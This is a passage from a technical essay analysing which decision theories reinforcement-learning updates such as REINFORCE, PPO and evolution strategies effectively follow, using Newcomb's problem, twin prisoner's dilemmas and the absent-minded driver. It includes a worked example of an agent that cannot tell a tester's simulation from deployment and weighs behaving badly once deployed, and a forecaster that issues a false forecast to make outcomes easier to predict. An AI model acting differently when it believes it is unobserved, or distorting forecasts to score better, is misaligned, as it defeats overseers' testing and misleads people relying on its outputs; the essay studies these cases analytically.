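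The evidential description is therefore more accurate for the average update. REINFORCE weights each action by E[r | a, π], an ordinary conditional expectation, which reflects any correlation between the action and the reward, whatever its cause. The causal description gives the same answer if nothing besides the policy links the action to things it doesn't cause. This is usually true in training, so "PPO is causal" is a reasonable summary of what PPO usually does.

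The two descriptions also differ if the update doesn't have access to p. One commenter asked what would happen if training added random noise to the weights within a group. Suppose, for illustration, the noise makes half the copies one-box with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. Across the group, one-boxers find a full box 82% of the time and average 8.2, while two-boxers find one 18% of the time and average 6.8. Under EDT, a player that can't tell which kind of copy it is should one-box.

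What REINFORCE does depends on which probabilities it uses to calculate ∇log π:

- If it uses each copy's own probabilities, the average update is −0.45 and the learner moves towards two-boxing.
- If it uses 0.5 for every copy, as though there had been no noise, the average update is +0.35 and the learner moves towards one-boxing.

Another commenter guessed that noise might reinforce one-boxing, but that would be right only if the program ignored the noise when calculating the update. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, could have the same effect if the program chose an action with one set of parts switched off and calculated the update with a different set switched off. Evolution strategies deliberately add noise to the weights and compare the resulting policies as wholes.

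### The tickle defence in philosophy

The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that the tickle defence applies well beyond smoking. Anything that lets a predictor forecast a rational person's choice must work through that person's beliefs and desires. People who know their own beliefs and desires therefore already have the evidence their choice would provide. Eells called this knowledge a metatickle, and concluded that EDT would recommend two-boxing to such people.

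But in Skyrms's model of deliberation, such a person can remain undecided. Huttegger attributes this to the model's assumption that the choice stops being evidence only as the person becomes certain what they will do. In Huttegger's model, the link between choice and prediction keeps weakening as the person learns about their attitudes, whether or not they have decided.

With the rewards used above, EDT favours one-boxing by 10g − 5, where g is the probability of a full box given one-boxing minus the probability given two-boxing. If g starts at 0.8, one-boxing looks better by 3 and the person leans towards it. Once deliberation has reduced g below 0.5, two-boxing looks better and the person starts to lean towards that instead. If g reaches 0, two-boxing is better by 5, which is the action term in REINFORCE. In Skyrms's model, by contrast, deliberation can stop when g is 0.5.

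Huttegger doesn't claim that this always works. If the predictor knows something about how a person chooses that the person can't discover by reflection, g may stay large and EDT may still recommend one-boxing. Huttegger says such people lack integrity, meaning that something other than their beliefs, desires and decision rule influences what they do. A shared random seed has the same effect on a learner, because the predictor then knows something that can't be inferred from the action probabilities.

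The philosopher David Lewis objected to the tickle defence that decision theory should also advise people who don't fully know their own minds. Huttegger answers that when we compare two theories, we should consider the best version of each. For learning algorithms, Lewis's objection applies more to the trained policy than to the update rule. The program that trains a language model can calculate the probability of an action the model took, but the model itself may be poor at estimating how likely it was to take one box. Even if the tickle defence correctly describes PPO's update, it need not describe how the trained model reasons.

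### Forecasts that affect what they forecast

Supervised learning has the same two-part gradient when a forecast influences the event it predicts. Suppose a program publishes a probability x that a bank will fail, and a higher forecast makes more customers withdraw their money. Let the true probability of failure be f(x) = 0.2 + 0.5x. A forecast of 0.4 is then self-consistent, because publishing it makes the probability of failure 0.4.

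If the program's penalty is the squared difference between its forecast and the outcome (1 for failure and 0 for survival), the gradient of its expected score has these parts:

> With the probability of failure held fixed: 2 × (f(x) − x) = 0.4 − x
>
> Through the forecast's influence on the bank: x − 0.5
>
> Full gradient: −0.1

A stop-gradient is an instruction to treat a quantity as a constant when calculating a derivative. Applied to f(x), it leaves only the term 0.4 − x in the gradient, so training settles on the honest forecast of 0.4. The full gradient is negative everywhere and pushes the forecast down to 0, even though the bank would still fail 20% of the time. This false forecast has a lower expected penalty, 0.20 instead of 0.24, because it makes the outcome easier to predict.

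Treutlein and Hudson's *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* analyses forecasters of this kind. It takes the distinction between stable and optimal predictions from Perdomo and colleagues' 2020 work on performative prediction, and shows that under suitable scoring rules the stable predictions are exactly the self-consistent ones. Repeatedly retraining on the outcomes of the previous forecast can find such a prediction. Starting from 0, this gives 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and so on towards 0.4. It converges here because each change in the forecast changes the probability of failure by only half as much.

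Ordinary supervised training has a stop-gradient built in. Once the bank has failed or survived, the program adjusts x towards that result without calculating how x affected it. But Treutlein and Hudson point out that a policy-gradient learner that draws its forecasts at random and receives the score as a reward would learn the forecast that scores best when its influence on the outcome is counted. REINFORCE leaves out only effects of the policy that don't go through the action. It therefore includes the response of customers, who react to the published forecast, which is the learner's action, whereas it ignores the predictor's response in Newcomb's problem because the predictor reacts to the probabilities behind the action.

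Treutlein and Hudson connect optimal predictions with an evidential theory of belief, and stable predictions with a causal agent that regards its forecast as merely correlated with the event. These labels fit only some forecasts. If the published forecast causes the withdrawals, a causal agent trying to maximise its score would take that effect into account and also forecast 0. A stop-gradient leaves the forecast's influence out of the gradient whether or not that influence is causal, so the self-consistent forecast of 0.4 isn't evidence that the program follows CDT.

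A stop-gradient also has no effect outside the calculation that contains it. Treutlein and Hudson warn that developers could undo its effect by trying many training methods and keeping the one with the best total score. That search would favour methods whose forecasts make events easier to predict.

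## Methods that score whole policies

Q-learning and REINFORCE credit a reward to the action that came before it. A learner can instead credit the reward to the whole policy it was using. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that reads the policy, a policy that takes one box with probability p earns 5 + 5p on average, so a learner that compares policies by average reward will come to favour one-boxing.

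### Repeating what worked

Oesterheld's 2018 result concerns a learner that faces a series of Newcomb-like problems and follows the law of effect: it repeats the choices that high rewards have followed in past problems of similar structure. Oesterheld showed that this learner ends up following EDT, and called the result trivial to prove. One short proof goes like this:

1. For each option c, the learner stores the average reward from the rounds in which it chose c.
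2. If the reward after c has the same distribution every time, and the learner keeps trying c, this average converges to E[U | c].
3. The learner chooses the option with the highest average, so in the long run it chooses the option with the highest E[U | c], as EDT recommends.

The proof holds regardless of why an option and a reward are correlated. A full box raises the average reward for one-boxing whether the choice caused the box to be full or a predictor foresaw the choice and filled it.

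A Q-learner also repeats what has worked, yet it can't settle on one-boxing against a policy-reading predictor. Bell and colleagues explain the difference by what the learner attaches values to. In the earlier work, it values the thing it chooses, which may be a whole policy. Their own learner chooses a policy but values actions. The two kinds of record look like this:

| What the learner stores | Average for one-boxing | Average for two-boxing |
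|---|---|---|
| Results of two policies, always one-boxing and always two-boxing | 10 | 5 |
| Results of single actions, drawn from a policy with p = 0.5 | 5 | 10 |

All four numbers are correct conditional expectations. But acting on the second row lowers p, so later rounds no longer resemble earlier ones and step 2 of the proof fails. Such a learner can stop only at a ratifiable choice.

### Which rounds go into the record

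The result also depends on how long the learner keeps a policy before scoring it. Suppose the predictor fills the box whenever the player took one box in the previous round, and the learner alternates between blocks of n rounds of one-boxing and n rounds of two-boxing. The first round of each block still reflects the old habit:

> One-boxing block: one round at 0, the rest at 10, average 10 − 10/n
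>
> Two-boxing block: one round at 15, the rest at 5, average 5 + 10/n

The averages are equal at n = 4. With shorter blocks, the learner credits each policy with too much of its predecessor's reputation and comes to prefer two-boxing.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes the data that followers of each theory would need. A follower of EDT needs only records of what similar agents observed, did and received when they faced the same problem. A follower of CDT needs a randomised trial in which an outsider assigns the actions and the predictor can't foresee the assignment.

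A learner's exploratory rounds can serve as such a trial. If it stores only those rounds, and the predictor knows only the learner's habit, the law of effect will lead it to two-box. So a learner that repeats what worked won't necessarily match EDT.

### Selecting ways of choosing

Albert and Heiner (2001), in *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, studied selection among players who don't learn within their lifetimes. Their model randomly matches players from two populations, predictors and predictees. There are two types of predictee. Backtrackers take their own predictability into account when they calculate expected utility, and so take one box. Disconnectors ignore it and take both. The predictors can observe a predictee's type.

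Albert and Heiner's approach is called indirect because evolution acts on an agent's type, or way of calculating, which then determines its choice. They found that evolution favours backtrackers, and showed that this result needs no unusual assumptions about causation, because the type influences both the choice and, through the predictor's observation, the contents of the box.

Suppose each type reproduces in proportion to its reward, using the payoffs above. If predictors identify types perfectly, backtrackers earn 10 and disconnectors earn 5, so the ratio of backtrackers to disconnectors doubles every generation. If backtrackers start as 1% of the population, they are a majority after seven generations.

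The result depends on predictors being able to predict each agent individually. If they know only the share s of backtrackers and predict one-boxing with probability s for everyone, backtrackers who still take one box earn 10s on average and disconnectors earn 10s + 5. Selection then favours disconnectors at every value of s. The formulas match those for single actions under a policy-reading predictor, with s in place of the policy's probability of one-boxing.

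### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies apply selection to a policy's parameters. They make many slightly altered copies of the policy, score each copy, and move the parameters towards the alterations that scored well. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used the method to fine-tune language models by adjusting all of their billions of parameters, which many researchers had believed impractical.

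*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) points out that ordinary reinforcement learning looks for better action probabilities, while evolution strategies search the parameters directly. Whether this difference changes the outcome in Newcomb's problem depends on which copy of the policy the predictor reads. Suppose the current policy one-boxes with probability 0.5, and the program tests copies that one-box with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4.

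| What the predictor reads | Score at 0.6 | Score at 0.4 | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| The altered copy | 8 | 7 | +5 |
| The unaltered policy | 7 | 8 | −5 |

In the top row, a copy that one-boxes more also finds more full boxes, so one-boxing grows. In the bottom row, the box is full half of the time for both copies, so one-boxing yields 5 and two-boxing yields 10. The copy that one-boxes with probability 0.6 scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7, and one-boxing shrinks. REINFORCE follows the same slope of −5 when it leaves out the predictor's response. If the predictor reads the altered copy in a fraction m of the tests, the slope is 10m − 5, so one-boxing grows only if m exceeds one half.

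The scores in the table are averages, and scores from single rounds vary by much more than the difference between those averages. With 240 rounds per copy, the difference of 1 is only about twice its standard error. Evolution strategies handle this noise by combining the results of many copies.

A program that alters the parameters doesn't score whole policies if it then assigns credit to individual actions. *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (2026) introduces a hybrid, ESRL, that generates one attempt from each altered copy and then makes the unaltered model more likely to produce the attempts that scored above average. In the example, suppose half the copies one-box with probability 0.6 and half with probability 0.4, and the predictor reads each copy. One-boxing attempts come slightly more often from the copies at 0.6, but their average reward is 5.2, compared with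 9.8 for two-boxing attempts. The hybrid would therefore move towards two-boxing, although a pure evolution strategy would move towards one-boxing on the same copies and rewards. The hybrid would favour one-boxing only if the copies' probabilities differed from 0.5 by more than about 0.35 in each direction.

### Selection within and between groups

A similar reversal occurs in the prisoner's dilemma when training compares groups instead of individuals. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, the program sampled groups of 16 attempts and graded each attempt by its average score against the other 15. Cooperators never score above their group's average and defectors never score below it, so reinforcing each attempt's difference from that average favours defection.

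Now compare two groups of this size, using the same payoffs, in which cooperating costs 1 point and gives the other player 2:

| Group | Cooperators' average | Defectors' average | Whole group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 cooperate, 4 defect | 0.47 | 1.60 | 0.75 |
| 4 cooperate, 12 defect | −0.60 | 0.53 | 0.25 |

Defectors do better inside each group, but the group with more cooperators has the higher average. A developer who trained several populations separately and kept the one with the best average would favour cooperation. But if training inside each population still compared individuals, it would keep producing defectors. The final result would then depend on how often the developer chose between populations and how much the populations differed.

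Comparing individuals across all 32 pooled attempts doesn't necessarily favor cooperators. Here they average 0.2 and defectors 0.8. Cooperators meet another cooperator 60% of the time and defectors meet one 40% of the time. The gap is 20 percentage points, but it would have to exceed 50 to make up for what players lose by cooperating. If the groups were split 15 to 1 and 1 to 15, the gap would be 75 points, and cooperators would average 0.75 and defectors 0.25. EDT makes this pooled comparison, since it evaluates cooperating by how well players do given that they cooperate.

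### Learning the value of a policy

Evolution strategies estimate the slope from new tests at every step. In *Policy Evaluation Networks*, Harb, Schaul and colleagues (2020) instead trained a neural network on pairs of policies and their results, so that it could predict a policy's expected total reward from a description of the policy. A program can then calculate how the predicted reward changes with the policy's parameters and adjust the parameters to raise it, without further interaction with the environment.

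In Newcomb's problem, such a network might be trained on policies with p = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, whose average payoffs were 6, 7.5 and 8. If it learned the line through these points, 5 + 5p, which rises with p, following the line upward would lead the learner to always one-box, a policy it had never tried. Bell and colleagues suggested this approach because, in principle, it avoids the problems of learners that assign values to actions, but they were unsure how practical it would be.

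Describing a policy is difficult in practice when the policy is a large neural network. Harb and colleagues give the policy a small set of artificial situations and use its responses to describe it. Training adjusts these situations so that the responses reveal as much as possible about how well a policy will do.

They tested this on Cart Pole, where the program balances a pole on a moving cart. They generated 1,000 random policies, ran each for 100 episodes and discarded every policy that averaged more than 30 out of a possible 100. Starting from five random policies, the method reached about 70 with linear policies. It came close to the maximum with multi-layered policies when it used fingerprints, but failed when it received the raw parameters as one long list. On Swimmer, a simulated worm, all five policies ended with higher scores than the three standard algorithms used for comparison.

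These results show that the network can extrapolate beyond the policies in its data. But the tasks were ordinary Markov decision processes, and extrapolation is riskier when the environment reacts to the policy. Suppose the predictor fills the box only if p is greater than 0.5, and the data contain only policies with p below 0.5. Their average reward is 5 − 5p, with no sign of the jump at 0.5, so the network would learn that one-boxing lowers reward and recommend p = 0.

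Later work extended the idea to predictions that also depend on the current state or action. *Parameter-Based Value Functions* (Faccio, Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2020) added the policy's parameters to the value function's inputs. *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, a 2025 paper that compares these methods, notes that a PPO-based version uses such a function only to estimate values and leaves PPO's update unchanged.

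That difference would determine whether a learner one-boxes or two-boxes in Newcomb's problem. A learner could represent exactly how the predictor responds to its policy and still learn to two-box, because PPO's usual update doesn't account for that response. To learn one-boxing, the update must also include the gradient of the value function with respect to the policy.

### EDT, policy optimisation or neither

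EDT and policy optimisation both recommend one-boxing in the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, so one-boxing there doesn't show which label fits a learner that scores whole policies. The two disagree in Parfit's hitchhiker. A traveller is stranded in the desert without cash. A driver who is good at reading people offers a lift only to those who will pay $1,000 on reaching town. Once in town, the traveller can pay or walk away.

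Let survival be worth $1,000,000 and let the driver judge correctly 99% of the time:

> Policy of paying: 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010
>
> Policy of refusing: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

Policy optimisation recommends paying. Once in town, however, the traveller already knows they have survived, so paying is worth $999,000 and refusing is worth $1,000,000. CDT and EDT therefore both recommend refusing. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, cite this problem as one where FDT earns more than CDT or EDT.

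In a simulated version that repeats many times, the law of effect can produce either choice. A learner that records rewards separately for paying in town and refusing in town will learn to refuse, as EDT recommends, because refusing leaves it $1,000 better off. The driver will then usually leave it in the desert. A learner that credits each round's result to its whole plan, including rounds in which it never reached town, will learn to pay.

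One could still call the second learner evidential because it applies EDT's formula to policies instead of acts. MacDermott and colleagues call this updateless EDT and distinguish it from updateless CDT, which evaluates a policy by what would happen if someone set it from outside. The two can differ when something other than a policy's effects links that policy to the reward. If a learner copies its policy from other people's records, and a gene makes some of those people both adopt a policy of smoking and get cancer, abstaining will look better in the records.

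Evolution strategies don't have this problem, because the program alters its policies at random. A copy that smokes more is no more likely to have the gene, so it scores higher and the program learns to smoke more. If the predictor reads the altered copies, an evolution strategy would learn to smoke, pay the driver and take one box, provided the copies vary enough to reveal the better policy. "Policy optimisation" describes all three choices, whereas EDT recommends refusing to pay and, unless the craving already reveals the gene, not smoking. If the predictor reads only the unaltered policy, the same algorithm learns to take both boxes, so neither label fits.

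In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, the decision theory label depends on whether the program alters one player or both. If it alters both, a policy that cooperates with probability 0.6 averages 0.6 and one that cooperates with probability 0.4 averages 0.4, so cooperation grows. If it alters only one, and the opponent still cooperates with probability 0.5, the same two policies score 0.4 and 0.6 respectively, so cooperation shrinks. MacDermott and colleagues draw the same distinction between updateless CDT, which defects because it changes how source code runs in one place, and FDT, which cooperates because it changes how the code runs everywhere.

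## Policies that act in several copies or on several occasions

When a policy plays against a copy of itself, each copy's reward depends on what both copies do. The training program has to credit that reward either to one copy's action or to both copies' actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, this choice determines whether training produces cooperation or defection.

### Grading each copy on its own score

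The program that trained Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas graded each attempt against the other 15 in its group. In the earlier example with 12 cooperators and 4 defectors, the average score is about 0.47 for cooperators, 1.6 for defectors and 0.75 for the whole group. Subtracting the group's average leaves −0.28 for each cooperator and +0.85 for each defector, so the update makes defection more likely.

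With these payoffs, defectors outscore cooperators by an average of 17/15 points a game in any mixed group of 16. Cooperating lowers an attempt's score by 1 point a game. Because no attempt plays itself, a cooperator also meets one fewer cooperator than a defector does, which lowers its average by another 2/15. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* derives a general formula showing that defectors lead with any prisoner's dilemma payoffs.

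The group's average score equals its share of cooperators, so it falls from 0.75 to 0 as defection spreads. As in Newcomb's problem, the program follows only the action term of the gradient, which is −1. It omits the response term, which is +2, so it moves toward defection even though the true slope is +1.

Updates are noisier when attempts are paired at random than when each is graded against all the others. In a group of four with two cooperators, random pairing puts the cooperators together one time in three. They then score 1 each and the defectors score 0, so that update favours cooperation. Otherwise, the defectors score 2 each and the cooperators −1. On average, defectors still score 5/3 more than cooperators.

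### Rewarding the pair

A commenter on the note pointed out that a program could instead reinforce each attempt according to a team's total reward. The total is 2 if both copies cooperate, 1 if one does and 0 if neither does. In the same group of 16, the average scores become:

> Cooperator: (11 × 2 + 4 × 1) / 15 = 26/15, or about 1.73
>
> Defector: (12 × 1 + 3 × 0) / 15 = 12/15 = 0.8

With team rewards, training favours cooperation. Cooperating still takes 1 point from the cooperator and gives its copy 2, but the program now credits the action with both effects, a net gain of 1. With individual rewards, it credits the action only with the loss of 1.

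The comparison group has to include more than the two players. If the program compares them only with each other, both have the same total, so it reinforces neither action.

With team rewards, cooperating adds 1 to the total whatever the other copy does, so both CDT and EDT recommend it. Cooperation after this training is therefore not evidence that the learner follows EDT rather than CDT.

This assumes that the learner is trying to maximise the team's total. But a language model also reads a description of the game, and Kimi's prompts listed each player's own payoffs. If training kept those prompts but rewarded the total, then according to CDT a model trying to maximise its training reward should cooperate, while one trying to maximise its own payoff in the prompt should defect.

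Another commenter expected that discouraging defection in training would push models away from CDT, because the main theories that support cooperating with a copy are EDT, FDT and UDT. But a model could also learn to care about its copy's points, which could lead it to cooperate while still following CDT.

### A driver who forgets

A single agent faces a similar problem if it makes the same decision twice and can't remember the first time. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes an absent-minded driver who plans the trip home before setting out. Taking the first exit from the highway is worth 0, taking the second leads home and is worth 4, and passing both is worth 1. At either exit, the driver can't remember whether they have already passed one, so they can't tell which exit it is.

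If the driver continues with probability p at each junction, the expected value of the trip is:

> (1 − p) × 0 + p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p²

Always exiting is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1. The best policy is to continue with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3.

The slope of this value, 4 − 6p, is the sum of one effect at each junction. At the first, continuing is worth 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p and exiting is worth nothing. The driver reaches the second with probability p, and continuing there gives 1 instead of 4, which contributes −3p. What a policy-gradient learner ends up doing depends on which of these decisions the program credits with the final payoff:

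| Decisions credited | Slope that training follows | Resulting policy | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 − 6p | Continue with probability 2/3 | 4/3 |
| Only the first | 4 − 3p | Always continue | 1 |
| Only the last one before the payoff | −3p | Always exit | 0 |

REINFORCE normally credits every action in an episode with the episode's reward, so it reaches the best policy. Partial credit gives intermediate results. For example, if the program credits the first decision with only 90% of a payoff that arrives after the second decision, the learner settles at p = 0.63.

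### What the driver should believe at a junction

Piccione and Rubinstein called the driver's situation a paradox. If the driver can't randomise, the best plan is to continue at both junctions, which is worth 1. On reaching a junction, a driver with this plan thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting now seems to be worth 0.5 × 4 = 2, so the driver wants to abandon the plan, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

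Randomising doesn't remove the conflict. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 reaches the first junction on every trip and the second on two trips in three, so the chance that the current junction is the first is 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5. If the driver now chooses a new probability of continuing for this junction and any later one, but still assigns probability 3/5 to being at the first junction, the best choice is 1/3. The only plan that the driver wouldn't revise in this way is to continue with probability 4/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19.

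Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that planning and acting do involve different considerations, but that a careful analysis finds no inconsistency. Piccione and Rubinstein had themselves described one way to avoid it. The driver can treat the present choice as affecting only the present junction, and assume that any other visit follows the original plan. With p = 2/3, the options are then worth:

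> Exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5
>
> Continue: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

The driver has no reason to change the plan. CDT evaluates the choice this way because exiting now doesn't cause the driver to exit anywhere else.

The result also depends on how the driver calculated 3/5. The method used, generalised thirding, counts visits and takes its name from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she doesn't remember earlier awakenings. Halvers say that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/2, while thirders say 1/3, because one in three awakenings follows heads.

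Piccione and Rubinstein also considered a rule similar to the halvers', which gives each complete trip its ordinary probability and divides that equally among the junctions on the trip. The driver would then assign a probability of 2/3 to being at the first junction. Continuing would be worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so a driver who followed CDT would abandon the best policy.

### Why the gradient agrees with CDT and thirding

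Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, proved that this agreement holds for every finite problem of this kind. They treat the probability of each action as a separate variable and show that:

> Slope of the expected value in an action's probability = expected number of visits × CDT's value for that action under thirding

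If the driver continues with probability c and exits with probability e, the expected value is 4ce + c². Its slope is 4e + 2c with respect to c and 4c with respect to e, and both slopes equal 8/3 at the best policy. The driver makes 5/3 visits on average, and 5/3 × 8/5 is also 8/3.

The formula works because a small change in the policy rarely alters more than one decision on the same trip. If p rises from 0.50 to 0.51, the separate effects at the two junctions add up to 0.0100, while the true gain is 0.0097. The difference comes from trips on which both decisions change, and it shrinks faster than the gain as the change in p gets smaller.

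This formula implies their main theorem, that a policy is stable under CDT with thirding exactly when it is a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker point of the expected value. At such a point, every action the policy uses has the same slope and no unused action has a higher one, so no small shift in probabilities gives a first-order improvement. This condition has the same form as strong ratifiability, with CDT's value under thirding as the reward for each action.

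A value-based learner can count visits without a theory of belief. Suppose it stores the average final payoff that has followed each action at a junction. If it continues with probability p, these averages approach 4p/(1 + p) for exiting and (4 − 2p)/(1 + p) for continuing. They are equal only at p = 2/3.

Ordinary Q-learning gives a different answer. When the driver continues past the first junction, Q-learning updates from its current estimate for the next junction instead of waiting for the final payoff. The two junctions look the same, so it uses one estimate for both, even though their prospects differ. Without discounting, its values for exiting and continuing are equal only at p = 1/3, where both are 1, and that policy is worth no more than always continuing.

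### When small changes aren't enough

Under EDT, the driver's choice at one junction is evidence that the driver makes the same choice at the other. Tewolde and colleagues combine EDT with the halvers' way of counting. Under this combination, a policy is stable if changing what it does at every visit to one kind of decision point would not raise its expected value. Because the driver has only one kind of decision point, only the best policy is stable. The best policy is also compatible with CDT with thirding, but in other problems worse policies can be too.

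*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the driver has to continue twice and then exit to collect a payoff of 6. If the driver continues with probability p at each junction, the expected value is 6p²(1 − p). CDT accepts the policy of always exiting, which earns nothing, because continuing just once wouldn't help. EDT rejects it because continuing half of the time at every junction would be worth 0.75. A gradient learner stays at p = 0 if it starts there, since the slope is zero, but from any p between 0 and 1 it moves towards the best policy, p = 2/3.

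A learner can get stuck in another problem, from Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*. Before deploying an agent, a tester may run it in simulation, and the agent can't tell simulation from deployment. The tester simulates with probability 4/5, at most twice. Behaving badly in a simulation ends the game with a payoff of 0. In deployment, the agent gets 10 for behaving badly and 1 for behaving well. If the tester decides afresh before each simulation and the agent behaves well with probability g, the agent's expected payoff is:

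> (10 − 9g) × (0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²)

A policy that always behaves badly has an expected payoff of 2. The highest possible expected payoff is 2.43, which comes from behaving well with probability g of about 0.55. But the slope of the expected payoff at g = 0 is −0.2, so a gradient learner that starts with g below about 0.02 learns to always behave badly.

CDT with thirding endorses that outcome. An agent that always behaves badly has a 4/5 chance of being in a simulation, where behaving well just once would give it a 1/5 chance of being deployed, for a payoff of 10. The expected gain is therefore 4/5 × 1/5 × 10 = 1.6. But there is a 1/5 chance that the agent is already deployed and would lose 9 by behaving well, and this expected loss of 1.8 outweighs the gain. EDT recommends switching to 55%, because it assumes that the agent would behave the same way in every simulation.

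A poor policy can also be stable under both theories. In another example from 2024, an agent chooses left or right twice, and at the second choice it has forgotten the first. It gets a reward of 1 for going left both times, 2 for going right both times and 0 otherwise. The agent knows which choice it is facing, so it can change one without changing the other, but doing so from always going left would lower its reward from 1 to 0. Always going left is therefore stable under both theories, even if going right twice gave a reward of a million. A learner stuck on that policy gives no evidence for either theory.

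Gradient methods often do well in practice. The 2026 paper compared several algorithms on 61 problems, and in its main results the gradient methods reached the best value wherever an exact solver had confirmed it. But the paper also constructs a problem in which they end up arbitrarily far below the best value. These methods calculate exact gradients, whereas REINFORCE can only estimate them from samples.

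### Where the agent ends

Piccione and Rubinstein mention an interpretation from 1957 in which the forgetful decision-maker is an organisation whose members have the same interests but can't always communicate. The prisoner's dilemma with team rewards fits this description. One can treat the two copies as a single player that chooses twice without remembering the first choice. If it cooperates with probability p, it earns 2p on average. With individual rewards, each copy's update treats the other copy as part of the environment.

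*A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* takes the opposite approach to the driver problem, arguing that modellers should describe such problems so that no one faces the same decision twice on one trip. One way is to replace the driver with two drivers, A and B, and toss a coin to decide which of them is responsible for the first junction. If A continues with probability p and B with probability q, the expected value is 2p + 2q − 3pq.

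If A and B share a policy, this is again 4p − 3p². But if the program trains them separately, p = q = 2/3 is no longer stable. From p = 0.7 and q = 0.6, the slope is +0.2 for A and −0.1 for B, so A learns always to continue and B always to exit, which is worth 2 on average. They do better than the original driver because each knows which driver it is. Splitting the agent in the model therefore changes the learner only if the program also trains a separate policy for each part.

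The boundary also matters in Newcomb's problem if the predictor runs the learner's policy once and copies the result. The action term of −5 then comes from the real game, and the response term of +10 comes from the predictor's run. A program that also records the simulated action and credits it with the reward follows the full slope of +5 and trains the learner to one-box. Cooper and colleagues rely on the same structure when they ask whether CDT can recommend one-boxing to a player who might be the simulation.

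Whether the optimiser counts as causal therefore depends partly on where the modeller draws the agent's boundary. If the agent is the driver at a single junction, REINFORCE follows the values CDT assigns under thirding. If the agent is the whole policy, the same update follows the gradient of 4p − 3p², as policy optimisation would for small changes. Both descriptions give the same numbers, so no experiment on this learner could show that only one is right.

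Describing the copies as one agent or two doesn't change how the program assigns credit. In the prisoner's dilemma with individual rewards, the program never credits an action with the points that action gives the other copy, so training favours defection under either description.

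## Bayesian learners and learners trained on recorded data

Bayes' rule determines what a Bayesian learner should believe after each observation, but not how it should choose or whether it should treat an action it is only considering as evidence.

In Newcomb's problem with rewards of 0, 5, 10 and 15 and a predictor who is right 90% of the time, a Bayesian learner can work out both the unconditional probability that the opaque box is full and the probability given each action. CDT uses the unconditional probability, and EDT uses the conditional ones. Two learners could therefore have identical beliefs, update them perfectly and still make different choices.

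*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes such problems with a hidden state, which the agent can't observe but may influence both its actions and its rewards. Here the hidden state is whether the box is full. The paper points out that the model can always be rewritten without an uncertain hidden state, while keeping the probability of every reward after every action. The new model contains only facts such as "one-boxing pays 10 with probability 0.9". EDT's calculation stays the same, but CDT now recommends one-boxing too, because the model no longer contains anything that was settled before the action. So a learner that knows only how often each reward follows each action doesn't know enough to apply CDT.

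### Planning several steps ahead

An agent that makes several decisions has another choice to make about evidence. Everitt and colleagues define three rules for predicting what it will observe next:

- The causal rule sets the next action from outside, as do(a) does.
- The action-evidential rule conditions on the next action.
- The policy-evidential rule conditions on the next action and on everything the agent plans to do later.

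A causal agent provably makes the same prediction whether it intervenes on its next action or on its whole plan, because an intervention carries no information about the hidden state. CDT therefore has only one version here, while EDT has two.

The two versions of EDT disagree in a problem about a parasite that makes people fond of cats. An agent has a 50% chance of being infected. It can pay a doctor 4 to remove any parasite. If it doesn't pay and is infected, it loses 10. Among agents that don't pay, healthy ones always meet a kitten and infected ones meet one 20% of the time. Petting the kitten is worth 1, and the agent believes that infected agents pet it with probability 0.8 and healthy ones with probability 0.2.

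Both evidential rules recommend leaving the kitten alone, since petting it would be bad news. They differ on whether to see the doctor first:

| Rule | Plan if it skips the doctor | Value of that plan | Value of seeing the doctor | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Pet the kitten | −4.4 | −4 | See the doctor |
| Action-evidential | Leave the kitten alone | −4.3 | −4 | See the doctor |
| Policy-evidential | Leave the kitten alone | −3.5 | −4 | Skip the doctor |

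An action-evidential agent that skips the doctor expects to meet no kitten 40% of the time, which would prove that it is infected. If it meets a kitten and leaves the animal alone, its estimated probability of infection falls to 1/21. The value of skipping the doctor is therefore 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21), or about −4.3. The policy-evidential agent treats its plan to ignore kittens as a sign of good health before any kitten has appeared. This lowers its probability of meeting no kitten to 32% and makes the doctor look too expensive. If its chance of infection is 50% whatever it plans, skipping the doctor saves a fee of 4 but leads to an average loss of 5.

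This disagreement depends on the paper's definition of a plan, which includes a second action even when no kitten appears and nothing is left to decide. In the example, that idle action has a probability of one half, which makes the plan look less typical of infected agents. If the probability were above about 0.62, the policy-evidential agent would see the doctor too.

In another of their examples, an agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 for two-boxing, before Newcomb's predictor makes its prediction. Both evidential agents refuse, since they intend to take one box anyway. The causal agent signs because the contract causes the predictor to expect one-boxing, and it then takes one box to avoid the fine. Someone who saw only the last decision would see all three agents take one box.

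### Agents whose actions come from outside the model

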